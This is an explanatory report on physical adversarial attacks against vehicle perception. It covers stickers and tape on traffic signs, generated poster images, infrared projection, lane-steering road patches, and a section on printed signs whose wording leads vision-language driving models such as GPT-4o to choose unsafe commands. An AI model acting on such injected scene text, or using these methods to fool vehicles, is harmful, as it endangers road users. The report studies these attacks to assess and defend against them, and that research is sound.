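# Deliberate Physical Manipulation of What Deployed Vehicles Perceive

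## How vehicles perceive the road and how they are approved

Driving software builds its picture of the road from cameras, laser scanners, radar and satellite receivers. Anyone who can change what those sensors receive can change that picture without breaking into the vehicle's computers. People can put stickers on traffic signs, paint false lane marks, project images onto the road, fire laser pulses at a sensor or broadcast counterfeit satellite signals. Academic work on such attacks against the learned parts of driving systems dates from 2017, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, counted 53 papers in the five years that followed. Many of the attacks are either hiding attacks or appearing attacks. A hiding attack keeps the software from detecting a real object, so that a car drives through a junction where it should have stopped. An appearing attack makes the software detect an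 object that is not there, so that a car brakes unnecessarily.

This report covers driver assistance systems, which steer, brake or warn while a human driver stays responsible, and automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human watching. Both are now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer traffic sign recognition (TSR), the camera function that detects and classifies road signs. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. A driver may notice a sign that the assistance system missed, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

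### From a stop sign to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, divides driving software into perception, planning and control stages. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error carries through to the vehicle's movement.

As a car approaches a stop sign on a 30 mph road, its camera captures the scene many times a second as a grid of coloured pixels. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled road images, then draws a box around the sign and attaches a label and a confidence score. The farther away the sign is, the fewer pixels the detector has to identify it from. A sign L metres wide and D metres away has a width of fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length, so it appears half as wide at 40 metres as at 20.

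Detectors miss objects in some frames even when nobody interferes, so a tracker links detections from frame to frame. It starts a track only after H detections in a row and deletes it only after R misses in a row. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research tracker uses R = 40. At twenty frames a second, a car travelling at 30 mph covers about four metres in six frames (0.3 seconds) and nearly 27 metres in 40 frames (two seconds).

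While the stop sign's track exists, the planner computes a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller turns the profile into brake commands. The car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 30 mph, that is 15 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and about 26 metres with comfortable braking (3.4 m/s²). A hiding attack therefore has to keep the sign off the tracker's list when the car reaches its last possible braking point. Missed detections after that point come too late to matter, and scattered misses before it do not delete the track.

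Wang, Luo and their co-authors tested how this affects published attacks. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attack methods and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, at the angle a passing car would see them. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range, then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car running Apollo's planner. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but no simulated car crossed the stop line in tests at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

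In one attack, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking limit for 30 mph. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, which is less than one in a million. The 71.2% figure is also weaker than it looks because it is a plain average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands that detector could not find the unaltered sign either.

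This gap is only partly reassuring, because much of it came from how the attacks were designed rather than from the car. The same researchers made new patterns that concentrated on the distances where misses affect braking. One attack that had never caused a violation at 35 mph now caused one in all ten runs, though at 25 mph it caused a violation in only one of ten, even after further adjustment. The simulation probably favours the car, because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses can come in consecutive frames, which is what deletes a track.

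Some driving systems use one large network, instead of these separate stages, to turn camera images into a planned path. Shen and colleagues described such end-to-end designs as demonstrations in 2022, but manufacturers have since put them into cars on sale. The stop sign must still influence the path, but there may be no tracker whose contents an engineer can inspect.

### What each sensor contributes

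Only the camera can properly read the stop sign, because it records colour, lettering and fine detail. Cameras are also cheap, but they work poorly in low light and have to infer distance. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of infrared laser pulses. The result is a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, in which the sign appears as a flat plate on a pole. Radar also measures distance, using radio waves, and obtains an object's speed from the change in frequency of the echo. It keeps working in fog and rain, but its resolution is much coarser.

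Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, give the vehicle's absolute position. An inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, keeps the position estimate updated when the satellite signal drops out. Software combines the two, often with a map and other sensors, to locate the vehicle to within centimetres. A position error can cause mistakes even when the vehicle detects its surroundings correctly, because the software may apply the map's lanes and stop lines in the wrong place.

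Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Engineers can merge the raw data before detection (early fusion), or run a separate detector on each sensor's data and reconcile the results (late fusion). Fusion is the usual answer to the worry that one sensor might be fooled, and it helps somewhat when the sensors measure the same thing. For example, lidar can be used to check camera data on whether a lorry is blocking the lane, but it is little help in checking whether a sign reads 30 or 80.

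### Approval within a stated domain

No maker can show that a vehicle drives safely everywhere, so approval starts by limiting the safety claim to certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which a driving system is designed and approved to work. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* includes the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Such a vehicle could be a shuttle serving a hospital district.

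Under the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the maker of such a shuttle must show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping (Hawkins, *Defining the operating environment*). The shuttle should detect dusk, for instance, and park. Hawkins also warns that if the maker leaves an important condition out of the description, the assurance process may never cover it.

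The maker tests the shuttle on a sample of the scenarios it is likely to meet within its ODD, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans or low sun behind a traffic light. These tests are run in simulation, on a test track and on real streets. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Some risk is acceptable, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) counts it as unreasonable when the overall level, for occupants and other road users, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. After approval, the maker continues to collect and report safety evidence from vehicles on the road, partly to find out what the tests missed. This is called in-service monitoring.

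The same logic underlies the first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require simulation, track tests and real-world trials before approval, and continuous monitoring afterwards. The draft on which the US road safety regulator sought comments in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026) would also require a valid safety case. The rules do not cover driver assistance. The process is not yet complete. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the text of the binding version on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections.

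### Ordinary shift and chosen shift

Tests on a sample of inputs are evidence of how a model will perform in use only if the conditions in use resemble those in the sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers used to train and test a model and those it receives in use. For example, a detector trained on clean signs in summer makes more errors on signs covered in wet snow.

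An ODD is partly meant to keep such shifts out, but it does so imperfectly. It lists conditions that people can name, whereas a learned model's competence depends on the range of images in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that these two sets of boundaries do not always match. For example, "daylight, under 25 mph" covers an enormous variety of images, some of them unlike anything in the training set. The paper notes that this mismatch is to be expected because engineers often use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, but the approval process still requires a specification.

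Adversarial shift is a distribution shift that someone chooses in order to make the model fail. It differs from other shifts in how the input came about, and the input itself need not look strange. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80. Windows and windscreens reflect patches of sunlight onto signs every day, and most presumably do no harm, but the experimenters could place a patch where it caused a misreading.

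Snow, dirt and new road layouts make the scenes a vehicle meets in service differ from those in its tests, but these differences don't depend on where the model is weak. An attacker looks for scenes on which the model fails, keeps those that can be physically staged, and makes them more likely in service. For example, wear and weather would almost never produce a particular sticker pattern on a sign, but the pattern is certain to be there once someone has glued it on. A scene's rarity in the tests therefore offers no protection against an attacker, which is a problem for any safety argument that dismisses a hazard as too improbable to matter.

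### Three questions to ask of every attack

Published attacks vary so much in realism that a success rate means little by itself. Three questions make the cases comparable.

An attack's threat model is what the attacker must know and be able to reach. A 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the target's internals, in a grey-box attack partial knowledge, and in a black-box attack none. Black-box attackers often develop a pattern against a public model and hope that it also works on the real target. In their review, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while studies of lidar and radar mostly assumed inside knowledge. The access required also varies widely. A sticker requires access to one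 sign and then affects every car that passes, while a laser attack needs a line of sight to a particular, usually moving, vehicle.

An attack succeeds at the component level if one model or sensor gives a wrong output, and at the system level if the vehicle does or displays something different. In the stop-sign simulations, the success rate was 71% at the component level and zero at the system level. Researchers have mostly reported component-level success, which is easier to measure. Of the works that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 90.5% reported component-level results and 25.4% reported system-level results (some reported both).

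Most of the studies in the 2026 review by Khan and colleagues used simulators or recorded data, and only a minority involved physical trials, understandably given the cost and safety concerns. Attacks can work better or worse on commercial products than expected. In 2024 Wang and colleagues tried published black-box hiding attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the combinations, but certain functions of certain cars failed every time. One likely reason so many attacks had no effect is a design the team found to be common in these products, in which the car keeps a recognised sign in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, while one that plants a false sign needs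 to succeed only once.

A manipulated sign may be inside the operational design domain (ODD), outside it, or a different kind of thing. Suppose the shuttle in the hospital district is driving at 20 mph on a mapped street on a dry morning, and someone has stuck a printed pattern on the stop sign ahead. Every condition in the written domain holds, so on a literal reading the sign is inside the ODD and the safety case ought to cover it. But the maker's tests sampled ordinary signs (faded, leaning, half behind a branch) and give no evidence about this one. The maker could exclude altered signs from the domain, but by Hawkins's logic the shuttle would then have to detect that it had left the domain, and this kind of attack works by going undetected. Perhaps the pattern should not count as an operating condition, because it is the act of a person who can come back with a different pattern once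 the maker has fixed the first.

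## Stickers on traffic signs

The printed pattern on the shuttle's stop sign has real precedents. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white shapes on a stop sign, and a neural network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Researchers could already fool such networks by slightly changing the pixels of a digital image, but that method fails on a road. A camera may not register such small changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and an attacker cannot alter the background behind a sign. The car's camera also captures the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, and one pattern has to work in nearly all of them.

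The team wrote these constraints into a single quantity. A computer then adjusted the pattern, δ, to make that quantity as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ)), t)

M is a mask that confines the pattern to certain patches of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the weight of that term. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, and Aᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to fit that picture. f is the classifier, and J measures how far its answer is from the label t that the attacker wants. Because the last term averages J over many pictures, a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly. The team used real photographs as well as digitally altered ones, since simulated views can leave out physical effects. They also shaped the mask to look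 like graffiti, which drivers see often and ignore.

With a stationary camera, the best set of stickers made the classifier mislabel the sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. A second set, which imitated written graffiti, did so at ten. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier mislabelled the sign with the best set of stickers in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled the unaltered sign correctly every time.

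These results came from conditions that favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and knew everything about it. They also cropped each image by hand before classification, so the network never had to find the sign in a street scene. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images given the intended label fell to 70%. Some margins were also narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop".

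A car's detector has to find the sign, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported that existing attacks did not fool standard detectors. But by December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had extended their method to a popular detector called YOLO.

The original method still works against better networks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used it to make two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. They photographed the sign from four distances, all under five metres, and tested four networks, two of them recent, on the pictures. The networks were right in six of 16 cases. After retraining with the paper's defence, they were right in 12, but the attack patterns were not designed to overcome the defence, and an attacker who studied it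 might do better.

### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the security company's researchers moved from laboratory classifiers to cars on sale. They began with a webcam and their own classifier, which read a 35 mph sign correctly when they covered part of it or put stickers in random places. When they calculated where to put the stickers, the classifier misread it as 45 mph. Tests with randomly placed stickers would have given a maker good evidence that the classifier tolerated graffiti, but little evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

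The researchers then tested a stickered sign on two 2016 Teslas fitted with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera, and the cars displayed a limit of 85 mph. They removed stickers to see when the effect would stop, and found that a single strip of black tape about two inches long on the digit 3 was enough to cause it. On a Tesla with the right features, the cruise control changed its set speed to 85 mph and the car began to accelerate. The tester braked well before the car reached that speed.

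The speeding seemed to happen only the first time the driver switched on the cruise control, and only with a double tap of the lever. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. Steve Povolny, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before truly autonomous vehicles arrived. Thousands of driverless taxis are now in service, so his prediction is less reassuring than it was.

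Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), a spokesperson suggested that a person would also have read the altered sign as 85. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. But a driver who read 85 would probably doubt it on a road where everyone else was doing 35, and the cruise control had no comparable check.

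Mobileye also responded that autonomous vehicles would check camera readings against maps. That would catch a reading of 85 mph on a road mapped as 35 mph. It is less useful at roadworks, where the temporary sign is right and the map is out of date, so the software has to accept some signs that contradict the map.

### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

Results from two old Teslas with the same camera cannot show how common such weaknesses are. The best evidence on that question is the test by Wang and colleagues, which found 28 failures in 30 combinations. How far one can rely on it depends on the details of the test.

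The team chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked in physical tests on models other than the one they were designed for. These were the 2018 detector version of the Eykholt method, an attack Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, and one Jia and colleagues published in 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt all three. On the models the attacks were designed for, the copies performed about as well as the originals or better.

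These were black-box tests, so the team designed each pattern against a public detector (a surrogate) and relied on it to work on the car too. They used two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested stop signs and 25 mph signs. One of the four cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions give the 30 combinations.

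The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an alteration as successful if the car failed to display the sign when its driver would have needed it. That means before the car passes a stop sign, but as it passes a speed limit sign, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

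Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the others never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. No attack worked against that car's speed-limit function.

Published success rates also did not reliably predict which attack would work. The 2018 attack had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from that car every time. The 2022 attack had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. An attacker could not have known in advance which pattern to print, but could have found out by borrowing or renting the car for testing, as the researchers did.

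Three runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that works with probability q fails three times in a row with probability (1 − q)³, which is still 5% when q is 0.63. Three failures out of three are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The results are much stronger as a group. An attack with a true rate of 51.6% would fail all three runs only about 11% of the time, so it is not credible that 28 of 30 combinations did so by luck.

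Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed anything, since each approach to the sign already gives the car many chances to detect it. They also point out that 30 runs of every test would have taken at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would have changed. That is a fair defence of the design, but it does not show how the same patterns perform at dusk, in rain or at 30 mph.

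The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with traffic sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That looks generous, because the figure includes all sales of five brands and the team tested one model from each of four.

### Why a sign is harder to hide than to fake

A second experiment revealed the memory for signs that probably accounts for some of these failures. With the car standing still, the researchers held up a normal sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every run. Ordinary tracking cannot explain this because it lasts about three seconds at most. The researchers call the effect spatial memorisation.

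Suppose a car has k opportunities to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, so its overall chance of success is pᵏ. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With five opportunities and p = 0.5, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and an appearing attack works 97% of the time. To reach even odds overall, a hiding attack needs p = 0.87, whereas an appearing attack needs only 0.13. The real contrast is less extreme because opportunities are not independent: a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19.

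Wang and colleagues rescored the published attacks with a version of this calculation, using measurements at distances up to 30 metres and speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The last two columns of the table give results for the model each attack was designed to fool.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Combinations that worked on cars | Average success by distance | Success allowing for memory |
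|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against six other detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% before the correction for memory and 12.6% after it. For appearing attacks, however, the correction raises the success rate. Frame by frame, the 2019 paper's appearing attack was only about a third as successful as its hiding attack against the model both were designed for. After the correction, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time on that model and 64.2% on the others.

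Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the roof. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' software must also explain much of the failure. A pattern that exploits the quirks of one network may have no effect on another.

The 5 mph test speed also made the attack harder, because a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If each second counts as one opportunity, an attack with p = 0.9 would hide the sign in about 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. Some patterns that failed on the roof might therefore do better on a street, though nobody has published that test.

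A car can recognise a stop sign in time to display it but too late to brake for it. The 2018 attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres and in 65.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs it has detected would usually recognise the sign in that last stretch and display it, so the attack counts as a failure. At 30 mph, however, even hard braking takes 15 metres. If the detector would have read a clean sign from farther away, the attack has delayed recognition until the car can no longer stop before the junction. This hardly matters to a driver who has already seen the sign, but for a vehicle that brakes by itself, the attack's success rate after allowing for memory may understate the danger.

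Engineers could make it harder to fool a car with a false sign by requiring the car to recognise a sign twice before storing it in memory. With five opportunities and a success probability of 0.2 at each, an attack that makes a false sign appear would see its overall chance of success fall from 67% to 26%. However, the same rule would make real signs easier to hide, because the car could recognise a sign once and still ignore it. An attack that hides the sign with probability 0.8 at each opportunity would see its overall chance of success rise from 33% to 74%. A maker has to decide which error is worse for each type of sign, and an attacker who learns of the decision can try to cause the other error.

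An attack that makes one speed-limit sign read as another, such as the tape on the 3, has to work far from the sign if the vehicle keeps its first reading, but close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. The tests did not cover which of these the vehicle does.

Unlike a sign, a traffic light changes, so a car cannot safely rely on a stored record of its colour. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), researchers put a printed patch directly under a traffic light and drove a research vehicle towards it in fully autonomous mode. The vehicle's software combined its detections with a detailed map, which can confirm that a light exists but not which lamp is lit, and it still sometimes mistook red for green.

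### Patterns that look harmless to people

If planting false signs is easier than hiding real ones, an attacker's main difficulty is that people may notice the false signs. Early attacks that made detectors report signs that weren't there used patterns that looked like coloured noise. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered a text-to-image generator towards images, including one with pandas, that a detector detects as a particular sign but people take for a logo or street art.

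The researchers, some of whom had worked on the test of four commercial cars, printed these images as posters 60 centimetres across and tried them on two cars from leading brands. They drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. That is about the rate expected when the car's memory is taken into account, and far higher than any hiding attack achieved on the roof.

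The posters also transferred well between models. Across eight detectors, they succeeded in 82.7% of simulated scenes, compared with 17.0% for the 2019 appearing attack. The older pattern scored 98.6% on the detector it was designed for but failed on most of the others. It is not certain why the newer images transfer better. One plausible reason is that they share broad features with real signs, such as shape and colouring, which any detector must use.

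Ma and colleagues also tested whether a false stop sign would make a simulated car brake. The car stopped in all ten runs for the new posters and in none for the older patterns. The detector recognised the posters from as far away as 30 metres, but it recognised the 2019 pattern only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's plan. A single recognition is enough to make a sign appear on the dashboard display, but the car must recognise the sign early enough to stop. On the commercial cars, the team recorded only what appeared on the display, so the evidence of braking comes only from simulation.

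How inconspicuous the posters are is debatable. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the new images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, though this was higher than the 12% to 18% for earlier patterns without readable sign text. The survey may not reflect what drivers would notice, since they see a sign for only a second or two.

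Disguising an attack tends to make it less effective. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) designed false stop signs for pedestrians to carry. It first tried disguising them as pictures such as a mountain scene, with poor results, then settled on a red camellia, whose colour and structure are closer to those of a stop sign.

Attackers who alter a real sign face the same problem, because drivers look at the same digits and symbols that matter most to the software. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the pattern to the sign's rim and matched its colour and texture to the background. They report success rates of up to 90% and say that printed versions kept working from different distances and angles. However, they attacked classifiers, as in the 2017 experiments, and did not test a car.

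An attacker can also alter a sign's appearance with near-infrared light, which people cannot see but camera sensors detect unless a filter blocks it. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a strip of infrared lamps that spins in front of a sign and draws a pattern the camera records, while the sign looks normal to a passer-by. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it off between cars. The device is more expensive and more fragile than a sticker, and a suitable camera filter should defeat it, though the filter would also reduce night vision somewhat.

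These designs weaken an informal defence, which is that people notice defaced signs and report them. A road authority can inspect its own signs and replace those with stickers on them, but it has no reason to inspect a T-shirt or an advertisement on the back of a van, and displaying a picture of pandas does not violate traffic law.

### Written instructions that mislead a driving model

The attacks described so far use patterns that mean nothing to a human reader, but a newer kind uses plain words. It targets vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Researchers have begun to build driving software around these models, hoping that general knowledge will help with situations missing from the training data.

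This weakness was known before it was used against cars. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that in 2021 Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the object according to the label. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Text in an image can also act as a command (*QuISE*, 2026), and for a vehicle this is the more serious risk.

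Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested the attack on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera views and then produces a driving command. In one scene, the car is waiting at a crossing while people walk in front of it. The right command is to brake, but the attacker wants a different one, such as a left turn. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can query it and knows the instructions the car's designers gave it. Because the attacker cannot know which frame the car will capture, a search program looks for wording and colours that work across many images of a scene.

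The researchers digitally added the resulting signs to images that the search had not used. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the driving model, the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice rose from 2% without a sign to 82% with one. With InternVL, a smaller open model, it rose from 33% to 51%, so the 51% figure greatly overstates the sign's effect.

They then printed signs and put them in front of a small robot car blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o wrongly chose to go forward 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead, and 93% with a sign beside the route. In one case, the model's written explanation included the risk of a collision but gave the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. The model had detected the obstacle correctly, so better perception would not have helped.

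Most of the signs' effect came from their wording. In DriveLM tests that aimed to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4o, and well-chosen words alone, in plain black and white, succeeded 66%. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, which would make them less obvious to bystanders who read only English.

UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works, describes this as the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that control vehicles and robots, so the evidence is limited. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024 that was not designed for driving. The tests used single images and included no separate emergency braking system, which might stop a real car before it hit the obstacle, whatever the model decided.

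Models built for driving may also follow instructions less readily. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), a driving model that reasons in text before planning a path often ignored openly malicious instructions. But the researchers typed those instructions in directly, and a model may treat a typed command differently from a sign in the scene. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that vulnerability to text in images varies with the model, the size of the lettering and the viewing conditions, and concluded that no single defence suits every model. A maker who switches to a newer model would therefore have to repeat the tests.

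Vehicles cannot be protected by training their models to ignore all written instructions in the scene, because they must obey many of them, including temporary ones such as a "Road closed" board or a sign in a construction worker's hand. Checking a command against the rest of the scene would help in the crossing example, since no genuine sign tells a driver to turn into pedestrians. It would not help with a false detour sign, because the instruction is reasonable and the only problem is who put the sign there.

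## Markings and patterns that steer a vehicle out of its lane

A car needs to read a road sign only once, but it reads lane lines many times a second and turns them directly into steering. Lane centring, a driver assistance function now common on new cars, steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how it works. A neural network finds points on the left and right lane lines in the camera image, and the software fits a smooth curve to each set. It then takes the average of the two curves as the path to follow:

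ρ(d) = ½[l(d) + r(d)]

Here l(d) and r(d) are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at distance d ahead. A controller calculates the steering angle that best follows ρ, and the car turns the wheel towards that angle.

A single wrong image barely changes the car's path, because the car limits how fast the wheel can turn. In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the limit was 0.25° per hundredth of a second. Even if one image caused a steering command of 90°, the wheel would turn only 1.25° before the next image arrived, and at 45 mph the car would drift by at most 0.3 millimetres.

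A run of wrong images is much more serious. If the wheel keeps turning at its limit, the steering angle grows in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways drift with the cube:

y ≈ v²rt³/6L

In this formula, v is the speed, r is the rate at which the front wheels turn to the side, and L is the distance between the axles. A typical family car at 45 mph drifts about 1 cm after a quarter of a second, 9 cm after half a second and 68 cm after a full second. There is therefore little for a driver to notice until the car is nearly out of its lane.

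Each steering error also changes the next camera image. When the car turns left, its camera captures more of the road to the left and the lane's centre appears to the right, so the controller normally steers back. An attacker's pattern has to overcome that correction, so it must also work on the new views that result from the car's deviation.

### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S. The researchers first hid a real lane line by placing patches around it, but even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, so that it could recognise a line from little evidence.

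The researchers then exploited this strength by sticking a few small markers on the road surface inside a junction. With Tesla's lane-centring function on, the car treated the markers as a continuation of its own lane line and drove into the oncoming lane on the far side.

Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, developed this into a systematic search for marks that people would barely notice but the network would detect as a clear line. They also used a Model S, and concluded that its lane detection was too sensitive. This sensitivity to faint lines makes false lines easier to plant than real ones are to hide. The same is true of signs, partly because cars remember them. As with signs, a stricter test for false lines would make the car miss more real ones, especially where the paint is worn.

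Tesla replied that the test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. The lab demonstrated the attack on 2018 software and did not report a success rate, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work today. Sato and colleagues also point out that the markers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane centring is not designed to operate. Lane centring nevertheless stayed on and followed the markers.

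### A dirty patch on a marked road

Tesla's reply holds only if the driver has time to act. Sato and colleagues tested this on roads with clear lane lines, using OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can add to many cars. Their attack pattern imitates a stained road repair patch. It is entirely grey and leaves the real lane lines in place, and its stains are all dimmer than those lines, so a person still sees the correct lane.

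The researchers designed the pattern using video from the target road. They used a simple model of the car's motion to predict where each steering command would take it, and software shifted and rotated the recorded images to match. An optimization program then adjusted the stains to bend the path as far as possible to one side over the whole sequence, with a penalty for making them too visible. The attack was white-box, meaning that it required knowledge of the driving model's internals. The researchers also assumed that the car was travelling at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead.

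The team digitally added patches to recordings of 40 drives, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to push the car both left and right in each, making 80 cases. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a drift of 73.5 centimetres on a highway or 28.5 centimetres on a local road. The faintest patterns succeeded in 97.5% of cases and the others in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

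The 2.5-second limit is an official Californian estimate of how long a driver takes to notice a hazard and begin to brake. A driver who is only supervising may take longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. However, a car that reaches the lane line has not yet crashed, and the software may steer it back once it has passed the patch. In a separate simulation with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

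The researchers also measured how much predicting the car's motion improved the attack. With patches 36 metres long, the full method succeeded in every case, a version that ignored the car's motion in 50%, and a false white line, drawn in the most effective position, in 54%. At 12 metres, the full method succeeded in 66% of cases, the version that ignored motion in none, and the false line in 2.5%. Small false lines like those in the Tesla test therefore seem to have little effect where real lines are visible, at least on OpenPilot.

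Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, attacked four main types of lane detector and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well the whole driving system withstood the attacks. One likely reason is that these scores count errors image by image and don't measure their combined effect on steering. Small errors in the same direction add up, while random ones largely cancel out.

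In a physical test of the dirty-patch attack, the team printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of them. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the predicted 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to overcast midday levels, but the camera was stationary.

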